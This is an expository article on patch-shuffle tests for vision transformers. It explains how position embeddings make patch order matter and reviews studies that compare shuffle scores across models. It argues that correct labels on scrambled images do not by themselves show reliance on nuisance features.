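# Shuffled-patch images and vision transformers: testing for reliance on nuisance features and training against it

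## Vision transformers, patches and nuisance features

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches and processing them as a sequence, roughly as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that, with enough training images, this design could match or beat convolutional networks, an older kind of vision model that slides small filters over neighbouring pixels. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026) call the vision transformer the dominant backbone in many computer vision tasks in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*.

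A vision transformer can still give an image its original label after the image has been cut into square tiles and shuffled into a jumble. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled photographs of a keeshond (a grey, thick-coated breed of dog) and a magpie in this way, and the model still labelled them "keeshond" and "magpie" with high confidence. The same happened when they rotated each tile separately or copied tiles from the border over the centre.

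Qin and colleagues concluded that vision transformers rely on cues that people do not use, and that these cues stop working when the data changes. A less surprising possibility is that individual patches still contain decent evidence of the object, such as half of a dog's face. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the model computes and a definition of a bad cue.

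### From patches to a class

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch size of 16 × 16. The image yields a 14 × 14 grid, so 196 patches, and each patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies each list by one learned matrix $E$ (the linear projection), which gives one vector per patch. It then puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Finally it adds to every vector a position embedding, a learned vector that belongs to a slot in the grid and stays the same whatever picture comes in. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with $N$ patches $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

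$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the model has to learn any spatial relations between patches from data.

The sequence then passes through a stack of identical layers, twelve of them in the "Base" model. (ViT-B/16, the model behind the keeshond example, is the Base size with 16-pixel patches.) The main operation in each layer is self-attention. Write the vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$. Three learned matrices turn $Z$ into queries $Q = ZW_Q$, keys $K = ZW_K$ and values $V = ZW_V$, and the output is

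$$\mathrm{SA}(Z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V$$

where $D_h$ is the length of a query vector. Entry $(i,j)$ of $QK^\top$ measures how well the query of vector $i$ matches the key of vector $j$. The softmax turns each row of these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the new vector $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights. So every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onward. A convolutional network has no such shortcut, because its early layers only combine neighbouring pixels. After attention, each vector goes separately through a small feed-forward network.

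At the end, the model keeps only the class token, which has gathered information from all the patches. A last linear step turns it into one score per class, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The largest probability is the "confidence" in the keeshond example. The probabilities must add up to one across a thousand classes, which include dog breeds, birds and tools but no "none of these" option. The model can indicate uncertainty about a shuffled image only by spreading probability across many classes, and ordinary training on intact photographs includes no shuffled images that would train it to do so.

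### Why patch order drops out

Without position embeddings, the order of the patches makes no difference at all to the answer. This takes only a few lines to show. Let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, so that $\Pi Z$ has the same rows as $Z$ in another order. The queries, keys and values become $\Pi Q$, $\Pi K$ and $\Pi V$. The score matrix becomes $\Pi QK^\top\Pi^\top$, which is the old matrix with its rows and columns reordered, and since softmax works row by row, the matrix of weights $A$ becomes $\Pi A\Pi^\top$. Then

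$$\mathrm{SA}(\Pi Z) = \Pi A\,\Pi^\top\Pi V = \Pi AV = \Pi\,\mathrm{SA}(Z),$$

because $\Pi^\top\Pi$ is the identity. Reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and does nothing else.

The remaining steps of a layer handle each vector separately, so they have the same property, and so does any stack of layers. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the whole transformer encoder and names operators that work on sliding windows, such as convolution, as the exception. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves the same result by induction over the layers. For classification, if $\Pi$ leaves the class token in the first row and moves only the patches, the first row of the output and the predicted class do not change.

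Now put the position embeddings back. Let $X$ hold the projected patches and $F$ the position embeddings of their slots. The intact image enters the encoder as $X + F$. The shuffled one enters as

$$\Pi X + F = \Pi\,(X + \Pi^\top F).$$

The $\Pi$ in front has no effect on the class token, by the argument above, so shuffling the patches is equivalent to keeping the original image and shuffling its position embeddings by the inverse permutation. Qin and colleagues make this point in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. Shuffling whole patches leaves the pixels within each patch unchanged and makes only the position information wrong.

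The equivalence requires tile edges to fall on patch edges, so Qin and colleagues make the tile size a multiple of the patch size. A 32-pixel tile holds four 16-pixel patches that stay together, so any shape that lies within the tile also survives. A 24-pixel tile would cut across patches and create new ones with mixed content, which is a harsher test.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how much accuracy a vision transformer loses without position information, when it treats the image as a "bag of patches". They tested accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, with a simple linear classifier fitted to five labelled images per class. A ViT-B/16 scored 0.642 with ordinary position embeddings and 0.614 without any. They describe this gap as large, and it is large compared with the differences between their various kinds of position embedding, which scored 0.640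 to 0.642. But the model that scored 0.614 has no access to the arrangement of its patches, and by the algebra above it would score the same on patch-shuffled images. Most of the labels the ordinary model gets right evidently do not require the arrangement.

Such a model can still do more than detect textures. Its attention can combine an eye in one patch with fur in another, although it cannot use the fact that the eye sits above the fur. A model can do fairly well at naming the object in a photograph without knowing how the patches are arranged, but the arrangement matters for some other tasks. Candogan and colleagues add masks to the attention step that weaken the links between distant patches, and they report gains of up to 8.7% on small-data tasks where spatial information is essential.

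### Semantic features and nuisances

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) distinguish semantic features from nuisances in *Nuisances via Negativa*. A semantic feature has the same relation to the label in every setting of the task, while a nuisance is a feature whose relation to the label can change between settings. In cow detection, the shape of the animal is semantic and the grass behind it is a nuisance, because cows often stand on grass but not always.

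The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A recognition system tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

Formally, Puli and colleagues write $y$ for the label, $x^*$ for the semantic features, $z$ for the nuisances and $x$ for the image. They consider a family of distributions, one for each setting $D$:

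$$p_D(y, z, x^*, x) = p(y, x^*)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, x^*)$$

Only the middle factor depends on $D$. How cows look and how a cow and a background combine into a picture are fixed, but how often cows appear with grass varies. Suppose 95% of cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 95% of penguins stand on snow, with equal numbers of the two animals. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time. In a zoo where the background is unrelated to the animal, the same rule is right half the time.

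This definition doesn't refer to human perception or size. A semantic feature such as a beak can fit inside one tile, while a nuisance such as a snowy landscape can fill the whole frame. Shuffling destroys features that are spread across tiles and keeps those inside them, so it separates global features from local ones rather than semantic features from nuisances. The two distinctions may coincide on a given dataset, but this has to be shown.

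### Non-robust features and texture

The literature also uses "nuisance" to mean a disturbance that a good model should withstand. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, count shuffling as a nuisance in this sense. They found that vision transformers keep their accuracy under shuffling better than convolutional networks, and they list this as a strength, whereas Qin and colleagues considered much the same behaviour a weakness.

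The term "non-robust feature" comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to make a classifier fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) takes labels $y = \pm 1$ and defines a feature as a function $f$ from images to numbers. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if the average of $y f(x+\delta)$ falls below zero when an adversary adds the worst small perturbation $\delta$ to each image. Such features carry real information. Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a different class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. Every label looked wrong to a human, but the new model had good accuracy on the ordinary test set.

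Qin and colleagues borrow the phrase "useful but non-robust" but use it in a different sense from Ilyas and colleagues, with no adversary involved. They call a feature non-robust if it supports high accuracy on data like the training data but fails under distribution shift, that is, when the test data differs from the training data. This is the sense that matters here, and it also differs from the idea of a nuisance. A green pasture is a nuisance, but no imperceptible change of pixels will remove it. The fine pattern of a dog's coat may be a semantic feature and still fail on blurred photographs, because blur wipes out the pattern without changing its relation to the breed. Puli and colleagues hold the last factor in their formula fixed, but blur alters it. A drop in accuracy under shift therefore does not by itself prove that a model was using nuisances.

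Texture is a kind of visual content that may or may not be a reliable cue to an object's class. Grass is a nuisance when recognising cows, but few people would say the same of stripes when recognising zebras. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) define texture by repetitive patterns, fast local variation and fine surface detail. They distinguish it from colour and from shape, which includes both the outline of the whole object and the form of its parts. They also measured how much texture and shape remained after shuffling 800 ImageNet photographs cut into a 6 × 6 grid. On a scale where the intact image scores 1, texture stayed at 1.000 and shape fell to 0.176. Shuffling is therefore a good way to remove shape, but the texture that remains is not necessarily a nuisance.

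### The datasets

Most of the experiments use ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Researchers often train a model on ImageNet-21k first and then fine-tune it on ImageNet-1k.

Three further test sets measure what happens under distribution shift:

- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that easily lead models into misclassification.
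- ImageNet-C applies 19 types of common corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as cartoons.

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are all hard. A ViT-B/16 that Qin and colleagues trained on ImageNet-1k alone reached 77.6% on the ordinary validation images, 50.8% on ImageNet-C, 20.3% on ImageNet-R and 6.7% on ImageNet-A. None of the three benchmarks isolates a change in the relation between nuisance features and labels the way a photo of a cow on a beach does. ImageNet-C mostly makes features harder to read.

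### Two wordings of the claim

Qin and colleagues first state their claim in terms of human perception. They write that vision transformers heavily use features that survive the scrambling but are "generally not indicative of the semantic class to humans". They base this on the models classifying scrambled images with high confidence and with accuracy far above the 0.1% of random guessing, even though people often can't recognise the images.

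They ran no trial with human viewers to support that last point. Burgert and colleagues did run one, for a different purpose. Twenty participants saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and picked one of 16 categories. With a 6 × 6 shuffle, they kept 76% of the accuracy they had on intact images. This does not refute the claim about keeshonds, because 16 broad categories are much easier than a thousand fine ones, and a 6 × 6 grid is coarser than the 12 × 12 grid of 32-pixel tiles in a 384-pixel image. But it does mean that "unrecognisable" is a matter of degree and depends on the size of the tiles and the choice of answers.

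Even if a model can use these features when nothing else is left, it may not rely on them when the image is intact. Similarly, a person who can recognise a friend by voice alone over the telephone does not necessarily ignore the friend's face when they meet.

A stronger claim appears later in the same paper, that the scrambles "only leave nonrobust features". Puli and colleagues go further still in their summary of the work, writing that nuisances are "the only reason labels can be predicted" from such images. This would follow if shuffling removed every semantic feature, since in their framework semantic features and nuisances together account for everything the image reveals about the label. But a single semantic cue surviving inside a tile would make the statement false, whereas the paper's first wording is compatible with many such cues. Puli and colleagues themselves mention one when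 they discuss the limits of their method on photographs of birds, where shuffling does not corrupt small beaks.

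## Running the shuffle test and reading its scores

The shuffle test requires no training and no new labels, only a trained classifier and a set of labelled photographs. It has five steps:

1. Take a trained model and an image size that suits it, for example ViT-B/16 at 384 × 384 pixels.
2. Choose a tile size in pixels and check whether the tile edges fall on the edges of the model's patches.
3. Scramble each photograph separately.
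4. Run the model on the scrambled image and count the answer as correct if it matches the label of the original photograph.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance, with the same model's accuracy on intact images, and with a convolutional network's accuracy on the same scrambled images.

Chance is the weakest of these comparisons, since almost any cue that survives shuffling will lift accuracy above 0.1%. Qin and colleagues rely on it when they first present their results, but a model that shuffling barely affects and a model that has lost two thirds of its accuracy both score well above chance.

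The share of intact accuracy that survives is more informative. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues also subtract chance:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 means scrambling caused no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the model is guessing. With a thousand classes, subtracting chance accuracy changes almost nothing, so "retained" accuracy below is scrambled accuracy divided by intact accuracy. The convolutional network is a control, because any good classifier, whatever its design, may keep some of its accuracy on scrambled images.

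### Three scrambles

Qin and colleagues use three scrambles, and they destroy rather different things.

*Shuffle* moves every tile to a random slot. It keeps every pixel and doesn't rotate the tiles, so the overall mix of colours and the contents of each tile don't change. On average, only one tile ends up in its original slot, regardless of how fine the grid is.

*Rotate* turns each tile in place by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random, so about a quarter of the tiles stay upright. The coarse layout survives. The sky is still at the top and a dark dog is still a dark blob in the middle, although its outline breaks at every tile edge. Burgert and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. With a 6 × 6 grid, rotation preserved 0.293 of the shape on their scale, against 0.176 for shuffling, and both left texture untouched. Rotation also changes the list of 768 numbers that makes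 up a patch, so the equivalence between shuffling patches and shuffling position embeddings does not carry over to rotation.

*Infill* replaces patches in the centre of the image with copies of patches from the border. In Qin and colleagues' example, a 384-pixel image has 24 × 24 = 576 patches and the "replace rate" is 0.25, so infill replaces the 144 patches in rows and columns 7 to 18 with copies of patches from the other 432. It is the only one of the three scrambles that deletes content. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so what remains is mostly background. A correct answer after infill is therefore a better hint that the model can use the background than a correct answer after shuffling. It is only a hint because the deleted block spans half the image's width and height, and a dog in a close-up will extend beyond it.

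### Tile size

The same tile size produces a different puzzle at a different image size:

| Image size (pixels) | Tile size (pixels) | Grid | Number of tiles | 16-pixel patches per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 64 | 6 × 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 384 | 32 | 12 × 12 | 144 | 4 |
| 384 | 24 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 2.25 (tile edges cut patches) |
| 224 | 32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 4 |
| 224 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 1 |

Suppose a dog's head fills a third of the image's width. In an image 384 pixels wide, the head is 128 pixels wide and spans four 32-pixel tiles. In an image 224 pixels wide, it is about 75 pixels wide and spans little more than two, so a single tile may hold an eye and a good part of the muzzle. The dog is therefore much easier to recognize in the shuffled 224-pixel image, even though the tiles are 32 pixels wide in both.

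Qin and colleagues report that their ViT-B/16 scored 84.1% on intact images, 57.8% with 32-pixel tiles and 32.9% with 24-pixel tiles. The convolutional network, BiT-ResNet101-3, scored 84.0% on intact images but fell to 24.6% and 9.2% on the same two tile sizes. The vision transformer thus retained 69% of its intact-image accuracy with the larger tiles and 39% with the smaller, compared with 29% and 11% for the convolutional network.

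### Tiles that cut across patches

Unlike 32-pixel tiles, 24-pixel tiles have edges that cut through some of the patches in a 16-pixel grid. Along a row of pixels, patch edges fall at 0, 16, 32 and 48, while tile edges fall at 0, 24 and 48, so a tile edge runs through the middle patch of every three. The same happens down the columns. Only 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the patches in the shuffled image therefore come from a single tile. Another 4/9 contain a seam between two unrelated pieces of the photograph, and the remaining 1/9 contain pieces of four tiles.

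An aligned shuffle creates no such composites, because the model's patches do not overlap. Qin and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the high confidence on scrambled images.

Misalignment may not explain the whole fall from 57.8% to 32.9%, because a 24-pixel tile also has only 56% of the area of a 32-pixel tile. The convolutional network's accuracy fell steeply too, although it has no patch grid to misalign with. Separating the effects of misalignment and tile size requires an aligned shuffle with smaller tiles.

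Naseer and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). They varied the shuffle grid on models that cut the image into 196 patches, and accuracy peaked when the grid also had 196 tiles. This grid has the advantage of keeping every patch whole. Larger tiles can't explain the peak, since an 8 × 8 grid, for instance, would have tiles with three times the area, but their edges would cut through patches.

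Naseer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they blanked out parts of the image instead of moving them. Vision transformers lost less accuracy when the blanked squares' size was a multiple of the patch size. The transformers' general advantage over ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, remained even when the squares were shifted off the patch grid, although one large model, ViT-L, then lost a good deal of accuracy.

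A shuffle score should therefore be reported with the image size, tile size and patch size. For example, *CODI* (2026), which presents a training method for vision transformers that learn without labels, includes a shuffle test modelled on Naseer and colleagues' and describes a grid of 196 tiles as shuffling every patch. That is true for 16-pixel patches in a 224-pixel image, but the default model in *CODI* has 14-pixel patches, so an image of that size contains 256 of them. If the test used this model, 196 equal tiles would have cut through 240 of the 256 patches.

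### Naseer and colleagues' favourable reading

Naseer and colleagues, who consider resistance to shuffling a strength, compared DeiT with ResNet50 and concluded that position embeddings are "not absolutely crucial" for classifying correctly. They attributed DeiT's advantage to attention, which can combine information from anywhere in the image.

They also tested a model without position embeddings. It did reasonably well on intact images, and shuffling affected it less than it affected the ordinary model. When the tiles align with the patches, shuffling cannot affect such a model at all, so any accuracy it loses must come from tile edges that cut through patches. This makes it better than an ordinary vision transformer for measuring the effect of misalignment. When they trained the smallest DeiT with smaller patches, it became less accurate on intact images and more sensitive to the shuffle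 grid.

Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT models on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which an algorithm repaints each photograph in the style of a painting, so shape predicts the class much better than texture does. Under shuffling, these models did no better than a ResNet50 trained on the same images. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore depends on which cues predict the class in the training images, and the architecture alone doesn't provide it. The comparison with ordinary DeiT is imperfect, because the researchers also left out the usual augmentation, which had made training on stylized images unstable.

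### How good is the convolutional baseline?

The gap between vision transformers and convolutional networks depends heavily on which convolutional network is tested. Burgert and colleagues tested a dozen models on photographs from 16 broad categories, at 224 pixels with a 6 × 6 shuffle. A ResNet50 with basic training retained 28% of its accuracy. The same architecture with a modern training recipe retained 62%, close to the 64% of a plain ViT. Two more recent vision transformers, DeiT and Swin, retained 73% and 71%, while the convolutional networks EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 retained 24% and 22%. The differences shrank with a coarser 3 × 3 shuffle, where most models retained more than 90%.

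Someone who compared the ViT with the first ResNet50 would conclude that vision transformers are more than twice as resistant to shuffling, but a comparison with the second would lead them to conclude that the architecture makes no difference. Naseer and colleagues' comparison could mislead in the same way, because they list their ResNet50 among the models trained without augmentation and the DeiT models among those trained with it. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation and longer training lead a network to use a broader range of features. They also warn of another possible explanation, that some augmentations resemble the test. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of the training image, so a model trained with it has already been trained on photographs with hard-edged blocks in them.

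Qin and colleagues' baseline is harder to dismiss, because the two models were equally accurate on intact images. But tiles aligned with the vision transformer's patches favour it, because a convolutional network's filters slide across every tile edge and pick up the seams, while none of the transformer's patches contains a seam. Burgert and colleagues' tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so their edges do cut through 16-pixel patches, which may be one reason the architectures look more alike in their results. It can't be the only reason, since the ViT-B/16 still beat the convolutional network by 32.9% to 9.2% when Qin and colleagues used tiles that cut across its patches.

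### Permuting positions inside newer models

Many recent vision transformers no longer add a position embedding to each patch. They use rotary encodings, which leave the patch vectors alone and act inside every attention layer. Write $p_i$ for the row and column of slot $i$. The layer multiplies each query and key by a matrix $R_p$ that rotates pairs of their entries by angles proportional to the row or the column. The match between two patches is then

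$$(R_{p_i}q_i)^\top (R_{p_j}k_j) = q_i^\top R_{p_j - p_i}\,k_j,$$

which depends on the contents of the patches and on the offset between their slots. Shuffling the patches makes the offsets wrong. As with added embeddings, leaving the image alone and permuting the positions does exactly the same thing to the predicted class.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, did the latter. Their models use 16-pixel patches on 224-pixel images, so their results amount to shuffle scores for 16-pixel tiles, the smallest that line up with the patch grid. They also removed position information by setting the embeddings to zero or switching the rotations off. The figures below are percentages of ImageNet validation images classified correctly. For each rotary model, the permutation score is the average over the two permutations they tried.

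| Model in Mannes and colleagues | Position encoding | Intact | Positions permuted | Positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | added | 81.2 | 28.5 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B, strong augmentation (AugReg) | added | 78.6 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B, sharpness-aware training | added | 81.0 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| DeiT-III ViT-B | added | 84.6 | 32.1 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B, DeiT-III recipe | rotary | 84.6 | 33.8 | 38.8 |
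| ViT-B, different recipe | rotary | 83.9 | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| ViT-S, DeiT-III recipe | rotary | 81.3 | 20.8 | 24.0 |

The kind of positional encoding hardly affects the shuffle score. DeiT-III and the rotary ViT-B in the row below it share a training recipe and have the same intact accuracy, and after permutation they are less than two points apart. The two rotary ViT-B models differ by eleven points after permutation, even though they use the same kind of encoding.

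These scores are also much lower than the 57.8% that Qin and colleagues reported. Every model in the table loses between 49 and 61 points. Qin and colleagues call vision transformers "surprisingly insensitive" to scrambling, which does not describe a model that drops from 81% to 28%, even if 28% is still hundreds of times better than chance. A 32-pixel tile covers 1/144 of a 384-pixel image and a 16-pixel tile covers 1/196 of a 224-pixel one, so the share of the scene in each tile can't be the main reason for the difference. But the larger tile has four times as many pixels, and it holds four patches that keep their correct places relative to one another. The comparison is loose because the models are not identical, but it suggests that a little detail and a little correct local arrangement raise accuracy a lot.

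The last column of the table is a reason not to treat the fall in score as a measure of how much arrangement matters for the task. The ViT-B in the first row scores 24.9% when its position embeddings are removed after training. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a model without any, and it came within three points of the ordinary one in their few-image test. A network trained with position information comes to depend on it and fails when it is missing or wrong, even though a network can learn to do nearly as well without it.

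Mannes and colleagues also found more direct evidence of this dependence using a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In each of four models with added embeddings, they identified about 20 features that respond to particular bands of rows or columns regardless of what the image contains. They then swapped the values of these features between patches without changing the pixels. Taking the values from the same patch position in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between different positions in the same image lowered it by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models they could score. In one case the prediction changed from a coffee pot to a water jug. So these classifiers rely on the arrangement of an intact image, even those that can still correctly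 label a quarter of images without it.

The permutation results show that the supervised models in the table use position, but these models evidently discard much of that information by the last layer. In Mannes and colleagues' first model, a linear classifier could identify a patch's exact slot almost perfectly at the input but only 8% of the time at the last layer. A test that examines only the final features could therefore wrongly suggest that supervised models ignore position. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) used a linear fit to predict each patch's coordinates from the final features of various models. On microscope images with no natural up or down, the fit explained 86% of the variance for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and 97% for its successor DINOv3, but only 7% for an ordinary supervised ViT.

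### Insensitivity to shuffling and robustness

In a small test, the vision transformers most resistant to shuffling lost the most accuracy under JPEG compression and blur. This is evidence against Naseer and colleagues' reading, which implies that resistance to shuffling is a form of robustness. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained small models with and without position encodings on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then measured the share of accuracy they lost on damaged images. Under very heavy JPEG compression, the models without position encodings, which are the most resistant to shuffling, lost about 66% of their accuracy, compared with about 43% for models with added position embeddings and about 30% for models with rotary encodings. Blur produced the same ordering with smaller gaps.

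This counts against the favourable reading, at least for damage that corrupts local detail. A model that cannot use the arrangement of its patches has to rely on their contents, which compression damages. But Mannes tested only two kinds of damage on small models, and the result concerns the extreme case of a model with no position information. It doesn't show that, of two ordinary models, the one with the higher shuffle score will be more fragile.

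Removing position information doesn't always hurt performance much, either. Pawlowsky and colleagues fine-tuned a DINOv2 model with its position embeddings removed, and it was nearly as good as the original at outlining objects on standard benchmarks. It performed poorly when they enlarged the images so that each object covered many more patches, because its features then followed local colour and texture rather than the whole object.

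The favourable reading is still in use in *CODI*, which reports that its models stay "slightly but consistently stronger" than a DINOv2 baseline as shuffling gets finer, and counts this as a gain in robustness. It uses nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image from the training images with the most similar features, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of an ordinary classifier.

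A shuffle score also doesn't show whether a model can use global shape when it is available. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of synthetic images built from the same local pieces in two arrangements, each depicting a different kind of object. A classifier that ignores how the pieces are arranged has to give both images the same answer, so it can't get both right. Models trained without labels or on images paired with text, notably DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, scored best, while supervised models of comparable accuracy did worse. CLIP, which also learns from images paired with text, retained more accuracy under shuffling than any other model Burgert and colleagues tested, at 76%. Training on captions may therefore help a model both to use the arrangement of an image and to classify without it. If so,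 a high shuffle score isn't evidence that a model can't use shape.

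## What a correct answer on a shuffled image does and does not show

Qin and colleagues argue from accuracy on scrambled images to a claim about how vision transformers classify ordinary photographs. The argument needs three premises:

1. The model labels scrambled images correctly more often than random guessing would.
2. Scrambling removes every semantic feature, so a correct label can only come from nuisances.
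3. On an intact image, the model uses the same cues as on a scrambled one.

A correct answer on a shuffled image implies that the model relies on nuisance features if shuffling removes all semantic features and the model behaves the same way on intact images. But if some semantic features survive shuffling, the model may be using those. And if the model behaves differently on intact images, it may rely on nuisance features only when semantic ones are missing.

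A model that beats chance on shuffled images can extract information about the label from the tiles. That isn't a fault in itself, because in some tasks a classifier should use local information. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers that identify which generator made a synthetic picture. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on shuffled images got 99.43% right with 32-pixel tiles and 92.49% with 8-pixel tiles. The shuffle test is harder because the model doesn't train on shuffled images. But the result shows how much evidence small tiles can hold, and here that evidence is legitimate because the classifier is supposed to find the traces a generator leaves in fine detail.

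### What shuffling would have to remove

Puli and colleagues give an exact condition for a scramble to remove the semantic features. They write $T(x,\delta)$ for the scrambled image, where $\delta$ is the random choice of permutation, and call $T$ a semantic corruption if, in every setting $D$,

$$T(x,\delta) \perp x^* \mid z.$$

The condition is that, once the nuisance $z$ is known, the scrambled image carries no further information about the semantic features $x^*$. Knowing $z$ matters because semantic and nuisance features usually occur together. Scrambled tiles of snow hint at the shape of a penguin, for example, but only because penguins often stand on snow. The condition fails only if the scrambled image reveals something about the penguin that the snow does not.

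A semantic corruption also reveals nothing more about the label than the nuisance does. In this framework an image is informative about the label $y$ only through $x^*$ and $z$, so

$$p_D(y \mid T, z) = \int p_D(y \mid x^*, z)\, p_D(x^* \mid T, z)\, dx^* = \int p_D(y \mid x^*, z)\, p_D(x^* \mid z)\, dx^* = p_D(y \mid z).$$

The condition lets us drop $T$ in the middle step. A model that labels semantically corrupted images better than chance must therefore be using nuisances, as Qin and colleagues' argument requires.

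Puli and colleagues illustrate this with an "image" of three numbers. The label is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the nuisance $z$ is a normal variable with mean $Dy$ and variance 1. All three numbers equal $z$, except that the one in position $y$ has its sign flipped:

$$y=1:\ (-z, z, z), \qquad y=2:\ (z, -z, z), \qquad y=3:\ (z, z, -z).$$

The position of the odd one out is the semantic feature. A rule that finds this position by comparing the numbers is always right, in every setting. Shuffling destroys this feature by moving the flipped sign to a random position, but it does not change the sum of the three numbers, which is $z$.

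Take a setting with $D = 2$, so that $z$ has mean 2, 4 or 6 depending on the label. The best guess from the shuffled numbers is 1 if $z$ is below 3, 2 if it lies between 3 and 5, and 3 if it is above 5. This is right 84% of the time for the outer labels and 68% of the time for the middle one:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.841 + 0.683 + 0.841) \approx 0.79.$$

So a model can score 79% on shuffled inputs without any semantic information. If $D$ is changed to $-2$, the means become −2, −4 and −6, $z$ almost never reaches 3, and the same rule outputs 1 practically every time. Its accuracy falls to 33%, which is chance, while the rule that picks the odd one out is still perfect.

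The inference from shuffled to intact images is also safe in this example. Shuffling $(-4, 4, 4)$ may give $(4, -4, 4)$, which is a possible intact image with label 2, so no model can detect that it was shuffled. A model that uses only the position of the odd one out will answer 2 and be wrong. Over many shuffles it will score 33%, so only a model that uses $z$ can do better. Photographs are different, because a shuffled photograph of a dog doesn't look like an intact photograph of anything, and a model may well process it in a way that it never processes ordinary images.

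The definition also doesn't require a semantic corruption to preserve the nuisance features. Replacing every pixel with random noise would meet the definition, but every model would then score at chance, whatever it relied on. A low score is evidence that a model doesn't rely on the nuisance features only if the scramble preserves them while destroying the semantic features.

### Beaks that survive and dogs that do not

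A single local semantic cue is enough to break the condition. The example could include a fourth number, equal to 101, 102 or 103 according to the label, in every setting. This number represents a beak, which fits inside one tile and reliably indicates the class. After shuffling, a model can still find the number above 100 and read off the label. It is right every time with $D = 2$ and with $D = -2$, and it ignores $z$ completely. By Qin and colleagues' reasoning, its perfect score on shuffled images would count as evidence that it relies heavily on nuisance features.

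ImageNet has many classes like this. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of its accuracy a ResNet50 kept in each of the 1,000 classes after a 6 × 6 shuffle. The average was 24%, but accuracy fell unusually little for some classes, including corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall. Tiles of guacamole look much alike, and their appearance is a good reason to label the image guacamole.

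The opposite problem arises when a nuisance is too large to fit in a tile. Puli and colleagues imagine a task of telling cows from penguins, where dogs often appear alongside the cows. Shuffling breaks up the dog, which is a nuisance, as well as the cow. If a model labelled pictures "cow" mainly because it recognised the outline of a dog, shuffling would push its accuracy towards chance, and the low score would look like evidence that the model did not rely on nuisances.

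Infill, the scramble that copies border patches over the centre, has a different limitation. It would miss a nuisance on top of the object, because it would cover both. But it would delete a cow in the middle of the frame and leave a dog at the edge intact, so it could expose a model that relies on the dog. Puli and colleagues similarly say of their own corruptions that shuffling suits local nuisances and masking a region suits nuisances outside it.

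Whether shuffling removes the semantic features depends on the task. It comes close to doing so in one of Puli and colleagues' tasks, detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in chest X-rays. The size of the heart shows only across many tiles, whereas differences between hospitals' scanners can show within a single tile. For example, some scanners render the air in the lungs white. If a model could still detect enlarged hearts after a fine shuffle, it would be reasonable to suspect that it was recognising the scanner. There is much less reason to suspect a model of relying on nuisance features if it still recognises keeshonds, because a tile can hold an eye, a nose or a piece of distinctive coat.

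No further analysis of the same labelled photographs can settle whether the cue that survives shuffling is semantic or a nuisance. Puli and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds. In both, the label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the image is two numbers, each 1 or −1. One number is a semantic feature, which matches the label 90% of the time in every setting. The other is a nuisance, which matches the label with a probability $\rho$ that depends on the setting. The semantic feature comes first in one world and second in the other.

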